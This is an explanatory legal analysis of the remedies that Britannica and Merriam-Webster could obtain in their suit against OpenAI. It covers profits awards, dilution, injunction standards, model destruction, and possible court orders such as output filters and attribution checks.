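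The profits the publishers can recover also depend on which companies they sue. In *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out an award of nearly $43 million because the trial judge had counted the profits of the defendant's affiliates, which were not parties to the case. The Court held that "defendant's profits" means the profits of the defendant alone, but left open whether judges may look past a company's accounts when those accounts don't reflect its true profit. Britannica avoided much of the problem of missing affiliates by suing several OpenAI companies, but it did not sue Microsoft and so could not claim Microsoft's earnings from OpenAI's models.

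The publishers will have the most trouble connecting any profit to a false credit. They have to prove OpenAI's sales, and OpenAI has to prove its deductions. In *Mishawaka Rubber v. Kresge* (1942), the Supreme Court put the burden on a seller of shoe heels to show that its sales had nothing to do with the infringing mark. But customers could see the mark on each heel before they paid, whereas ChatGPT's subscribers pay first and may never see Britannica's name.

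Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions, and one answer falsely credits Britannica. If the fee is divided equally among the answers, that one accounts for less than seven cents of revenue. A million such subscribers would account for about $67,000 a month, before OpenAI deducted the cost of running its models. This estimate favors Britannica, because it assumes that the answer with the false credit contributed as much to the sale as any other. Even if Britannica's name helps to sell subscriptions, the publishers would need evidence that false credits do so, and not only accurate ones.

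If the court finds an award based on OpenAI's profits too low or too high, § 1117(a) lets it choose a fairer sum, as long as that sum compensates the publishers and does not punish OpenAI. This is probably the publishers' best chance of more than a token award, though a judge would still want some basis for the figure. The court can award attorneys' fees only in exceptional cases, usually those in which one side had an unusually weak position or litigated unreasonably. A case that raises a new and seriously contested question about AI is unlikely to qualify.

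### Why dilution may bring no money

The requirements for recovering money are much stricter for dilution. Section 1125(c)(5) allows it only if the defendant first used the diluting mark in commerce after 6 October 2006, which is no obstacle here. OpenAI must also have wilfully intended to trade on the famous mark's recognition, for a blurring claim, or to harm the mark's reputation, for a tarnishment claim.

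This is a problem for the publishers because their accusation fits tarnishment better, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to want to damage Britannica's reputation. ChatGPT looks better when people trust the sources it names. OpenAI could also know that ChatGPT makes mistakes without intending to hurt the companies it misquotes.

An intent to trade on Britannica's fame is more believable. If internal documents showed that OpenAI displayed well-known names to make unreliable answers more persuasive, the publishers might establish that intent, but they would still have to prove blurring. Without such documents, they could win on dilution but receive only an injunction.

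## The court orders the publishers seek

Even if the publishers recover little money on the trademark count, a court could order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT uses their names. The publishers ask for a permanent injunction, a court order that would stay in force after the case ends. The published accounts describe it only briefly. Ticong reports that it would stop the conduct alleged in the complaint, and Fortune (2026) reports that it would stop OpenAI from using the publishers' material.

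The order Ticong describes would cover an invented entry credited to Britannica, but the one Fortune describes would not, because the entry contains none of Britannica's material. Ticong's description is probably more accurate, since the publishers complain about false credits as well as copying.

The rest of the order's scope is unconfirmed, because no published account lists the articles or trademarks it would protect, and Piracy Monitor identifies the defendants only as OpenAI, Inc. and its business units. In their case against Perplexity, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster ask the court to bar "the unlawful conduct alleged herein" and list 14 trademark registrations, including one for the thistle logo. Their requests against OpenAI may differ.

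A court grants a permanent injunction only after a plaintiff wins, and a win here is a long way off. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in the older cases, and the Britannica case is waiting for his rulings in them.

The publishers could ask for a preliminary injunction in the meantime. The stay order, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reproduces it, lets any party seek "any other appropriate relief". But no account reports such a request, and the publishers would struggle to show urgency after agreeing to put their case on hold. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), the Second Circuit overturned a preliminary injunction partly because Citibank had waited ten weeks to sue.

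### What a court must find first

Winning a case does not automatically entitle a plaintiff to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on a method of selling goods online, and an appeals court held that an injunction should almost always follow. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said a plaintiff must show that

- it has suffered an irreparable injury,
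- money can't adequately compensate for that injury,
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction, and
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Second Circuit applied this test to copyright in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010). J.D. Salinger had sued over an unauthorised sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*. The trial judge presumed that infringement causes irreparable harm and blocked the sequel's publication in the United States. The Second Circuit agreed that Salinger would probably win, but it sent the case back because the judge should have examined the harm instead of presuming it.

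For the copyright counts, the publishers would therefore have to prove irreparable harm. Their difficulty in calculating damages would help them, because money is a poor remedy if nobody can tell how many readers ChatGPT's copying diverted from Britannica. OpenAI would reply that the publishers were evidently willing to accept money, since they tried to sell it a licence. That is a fair point, although the Supreme Court said in *eBay* that a willingness to license does not by itself rule out an injunction.

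The trademark count, count 5, probably offers the publishers the easiest route to an injunction, though it offers them the least money. After *eBay*, some courts stopped presuming irreparable harm in trademark cases too, but Congress restored the presumption in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1116(a), a court must now presume irreparable harm once a plaintiff proves false designation of origin or dilution. OpenAI could rebut the presumption, perhaps with evidence that its current models almost never credit Britannica falsely. The publishers would still need to satisfy the rest of the *eBay* test.

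### Saying exactly what is forbidden

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint. A judge couldn't, for that reason, just forbid "the unlawful conduct alleged" in a complaint. An order to stop infringing copyright would also be too vague, because the Second Circuit requires more than a command to obey the law. Broad wording in a complaint does little harm, since the publishers can propose more exact wording if they win.

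Music publishers including Universal and Concord faced this problem when they sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction against using copies of their lyrics "for future training of Anthropic's AI models", as quoted by Music Business Worldwide. Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court in Northern California refused on 25 March 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025), the publishers couldn't explain how many songs the order would cover. They had listed 500 in their complaint but claimed rights in millions. Barry Sookman (2025) quotes Lee's concern about the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the works.

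Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025) reports that Anthropic had argued it would be "virtually impossible" to exclude an undefined amount of unknown material from its training data. Britannica could avoid much of this difficulty by giving OpenAI a list of its nearly 100,000 articles and their web addresses. OpenAI could then exclude those pages fairly easily but would have more trouble finding copies on other websites. The court would also have to decide whether the order covered articles that Britannica publishes or revises later.

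Lee also found that the music publishers had not shown irreparable harm, and MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025) quotes her as saying that the "undefined nature of the relief" cast a long shadow over their request. The title of a law firm's note on the ruling, Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, is too broad for Britannica's case. Lee ruled before anyone had decided whether Anthropic's training was fair use, whereas a judge considering a permanent injunction against OpenAI would already have found it liable on at least one claim.

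An injunction would bind the OpenAI companies in the case, their employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It probably wouldn't bind Microsoft when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products. It also wouldn't necessarily remove Britannica's pages from Bing.

### Destroying copies and models

It is unconfirmed whether the publishers also want OpenAI to destroy its datasets or models. Ticong's list of remedies, the fullest in the published accounts, does not include destruction. The publishers' complaint against Perplexity does not include it either, but that case concerns retrieval, not training. Entangled Text reports that Britannica does ask for it in its December 2026 suit against Anthropic, but that doesn't show what Britannica wanted from OpenAI nine months earlier.

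The publishers did not request destruction in their complaint, but that might not matter much, because Rule 54(c) lets a court grant a winning party the relief it is entitled to even if the party did not ask for it there.

Under 17 U.S.C. § 503(b), a court may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the plates, moulds, tapes and other articles that can reproduce them. If training infringed copyright, OpenAI's stored copies of Britannica articles would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a model would, because it consists of numbers and usually can't reproduce most of its training text.

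European courts have disagreed about whether a model is a copy. In the Getty Images case, the High Court in London also held that the image generator was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, which had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court found that OpenAI's models contained the memorised lyrics and that this was copying. It ordered OpenAI to stop and refused to give it six months to comply. OpenAI could appeal the Munich ruling, and neither ruling binds an American court.

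If a US court decided that a model is not a copy, the publishers could still argue that it is an article for making copies, like a printing plate. OpenAI would answer that a plate prints one book, while its models do many things unrelated to Britannica. OpenAI would also have a strong hardship argument, because destroying a current model would harm many users who have never seen a Britannica article in ChatGPT. Destroying GPT-4 would harm fewer people, because ChatGPT no longer offers it.

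The choice would be different if training were fair use and only retrieval or answers infringed. The infringing copies would then be fetched pages and text in saved chats. Deleting the fetched pages would be easy, but deleting the chats would destroy users' records.

A similar Lanham Act provision, 15 U.S.C. § 1118, covers labels, packaging and advertisements that carry the mark, and the means of making them. For dilution, it requires a wilful violation. The provision suits physical counterfeits, such as handbags, much better than a chatbot, which generates a new "label" with each answer. The publishers would have to argue that the model is a means of making false labels, which seems strained.

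American precedents for destroying a model come mainly from settlements. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos. In its settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but not the models it had trained.

### Six possible orders

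A court could choose a less drastic order than destruction. The table compares orders the publishers might propose, though they have not necessarily asked for any of these specifically.

| Order | What OpenAI would have to do | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Block retrieval | Exclude the publishers' websites from ChatGPT's searches, including snippets | Answers based on those websites, and links to them |
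| Filter near-verbatim text | Compare answers with the publishers' text before showing them | Some lawful quotations |
| Verify credits | Show a publisher's name only when a retrieved page supports the statement | Some accurate credits, and a little time |
| Label excerpts | Mark cuts and link to the full article | Almost nothing |
| Ban the names | Remove the publishers' names and logos from every answer | All citation of Britannica and Merriam-Webster |
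| Retrain | Build new models without the publishers' articles | Possibly the current models, until replacements are ready |

An order to block retrieval would be the simplest to carry out. OpenAI would add a few web addresses to a list and discard any search results that match. This would stop most of the alleged copying during retrieval, although ChatGPT could still find Britannica's text on other websites. But blocking could make false attributions more common, because ChatGPT would have to rely on its weights when a user asked what Britannica says. Britannica would also lose any visits it now gets from ChatGPT's links.

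A text filter would instead target copied passages in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could split the publishers' articles into short overlapping runs of words, store a numerical fingerprint of each, and check ChatGPT's answers for the same runs. If too many words in a row matched, the system would rewrite the answer or cut it short. The court would have to set the limit. A limit of ten words would block many ordinary dictionary definitions, while a limit of 200 would let whole paragraphs through.

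The filter would also need exceptions for the quotations in Britannica's article about the duel, which Britannica doesn't own, and for the encyclopaedia's eleventh edition of 1910–11, which is out of copyright. A close paraphrase could get past the filter, and an invented Britannica entry would too, because it matches nothing Britannica has published.

Anthropic accepted an order of this kind in the lyrics case. Before Lee refused to restrict training, she approved terms the two sides had negotiated for Claude's answers, in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Anthropic must keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. It may change the safeguards as long as they don't become materially less effective. The music publishers can report failures in writing. Anthropic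 must then investigate and either explain in detail how and when it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can go back to the judge.

Loeb & Loeb (2025) notes that this agreement settled the part of the injunction request about Claude's output, leaving only training for Lee to decide. The agreement shows that an AI company can operate under a continuing duty to filter its answers. It is a less useful model for a contested order because it defines the safeguards mostly as what Anthropic was already doing. The reporting procedure would also work better for copied text than for invented text. OpenAI could block a particular Britannica paragraph after a complaint, but if it blocked an invented one, ChatGPT might invent another.

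Retraining makes sense only as a remedy for unlawful training, because it is the most expensive option and would do little about false credits. OpenAI would have to find the articles in its training data, remove them along with copies from other websites, and train new models, which would take months. The new models would still learn the name "Britannica" from many other pages, and might have less information about what its articles say. They could also still retrieve the articles from the web.

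### Checking a credit before showing it

An order requiring OpenAI to verify attributions would come closest to stopping the false ones that the publishers allege. It would require the check that Reed Smith's lawyers recommend. ChatGPT would omit or flag the publisher's name if the cited page didn't support the statement. A second model could check paraphrases, and an ordinary text comparison would be enough for direct quotations.

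Suppose ChatGPT drafts the sentence "According to Britannica, the duel took place in Philadelphia." The system finds that Britannica's page gives the location as Weehawken and removes the attribution to Britannica. That would fix the trademark problem, but the user would still get the wrong answer unless ChatGPT also corrected the location.

The checking model would make mistakes, and some true statements would fail the check because their source is a printed edition or a subscriber-only article. The order would need exceptions for text that a user pastes into the chat and for statements about the publishers themselves, such as the fact that they sued OpenAI. It would also conflict with a ban on retrieval, since the system has to open a page to check a statement against it. The publishers would have to choose between the two orders or let OpenAI fetch their pages only for checking.

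Labelling excerpts would deal with undisclosed omissions. When ChatGPT has the original page, it can compare the quoted passage with it, mark any gaps and add a link. This takes little work, and readers lose nothing useful. Because it works only when ChatGPT has the original text, an order would also have to stop ChatGPT from presenting a passage generated from its weights as Britannica's exact or complete text.

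### Why a ban on the names would go too far

OpenAI could use a simple word filter to remove the publishers' names from ChatGPT's answers, but this would eliminate almost all true credits along with the false ones. ChatGPT could no longer tell a student that a quotation came from Britannica, and a crude filter would even stop it from naming the Pax Britannica, the period of relative peace under British power in the nineteenth century. ChatGPT might also repeat Britannica's facts without credit, which the publishers would not welcome.

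In a California trademark case brought by the video company Cameo, Judge Lee temporarily barred OpenAI in November 2025 from using the word "Cameo" for a feature of its video app Sora. That ban was reasonable because OpenAI had chosen the word to name its own feature and could pick another. A ban on using Britannica's name would be harder to justify, because OpenAI has no other practical way to refer to the company.

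OpenAI could also object under the First Amendment. American courts are especially wary of orders that forbid speech in advance, and a total ban would forbid many true statements to prevent some false ones. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive information, and OpenAI's users have an interest in knowing where a fact comes from.

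The First Amendment objection is much weaker against an order that bars only false credits, because misleading commercial statements get little protection, though OpenAI might dispute that ChatGPT's answers are commercial speech. A requirement to label shortened text would also be easier to defend than a ban, because it adds accurate information.

Trademark law leads to a similar result without relying on the Constitution. In *Prestonettes v. Coty*, the face powder case, the Supreme Court saw "no such sanctity in the word" as to prevent others from using it truthfully. The Second Circuit's order about *The Lawnmower Man* likewise banned only the false credit.

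A court could make the same distinction for ChatGPT. It might forbid OpenAI from presenting quoted words as Britannica's or Merriam-Webster's unless its system has found them in the publisher's text or the user has supplied them. For paraphrases, where a judge can't expect perfection, it might require OpenAI to maintain a checking system and test it regularly. Reed Smith's lawyers suggest recording when and how a brand name appears beside generated text, which would help a judge see whether the system works.

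Occasional errors would not necessarily put OpenAI in contempt of court. In *King v. Allied Vision* (1995), a later dispute over the *Lawnmower Man* order, the Second Circuit said that contempt requires a clear order, clear and convincing proof of a violation, and a failure to make reasonably diligent efforts to comply.
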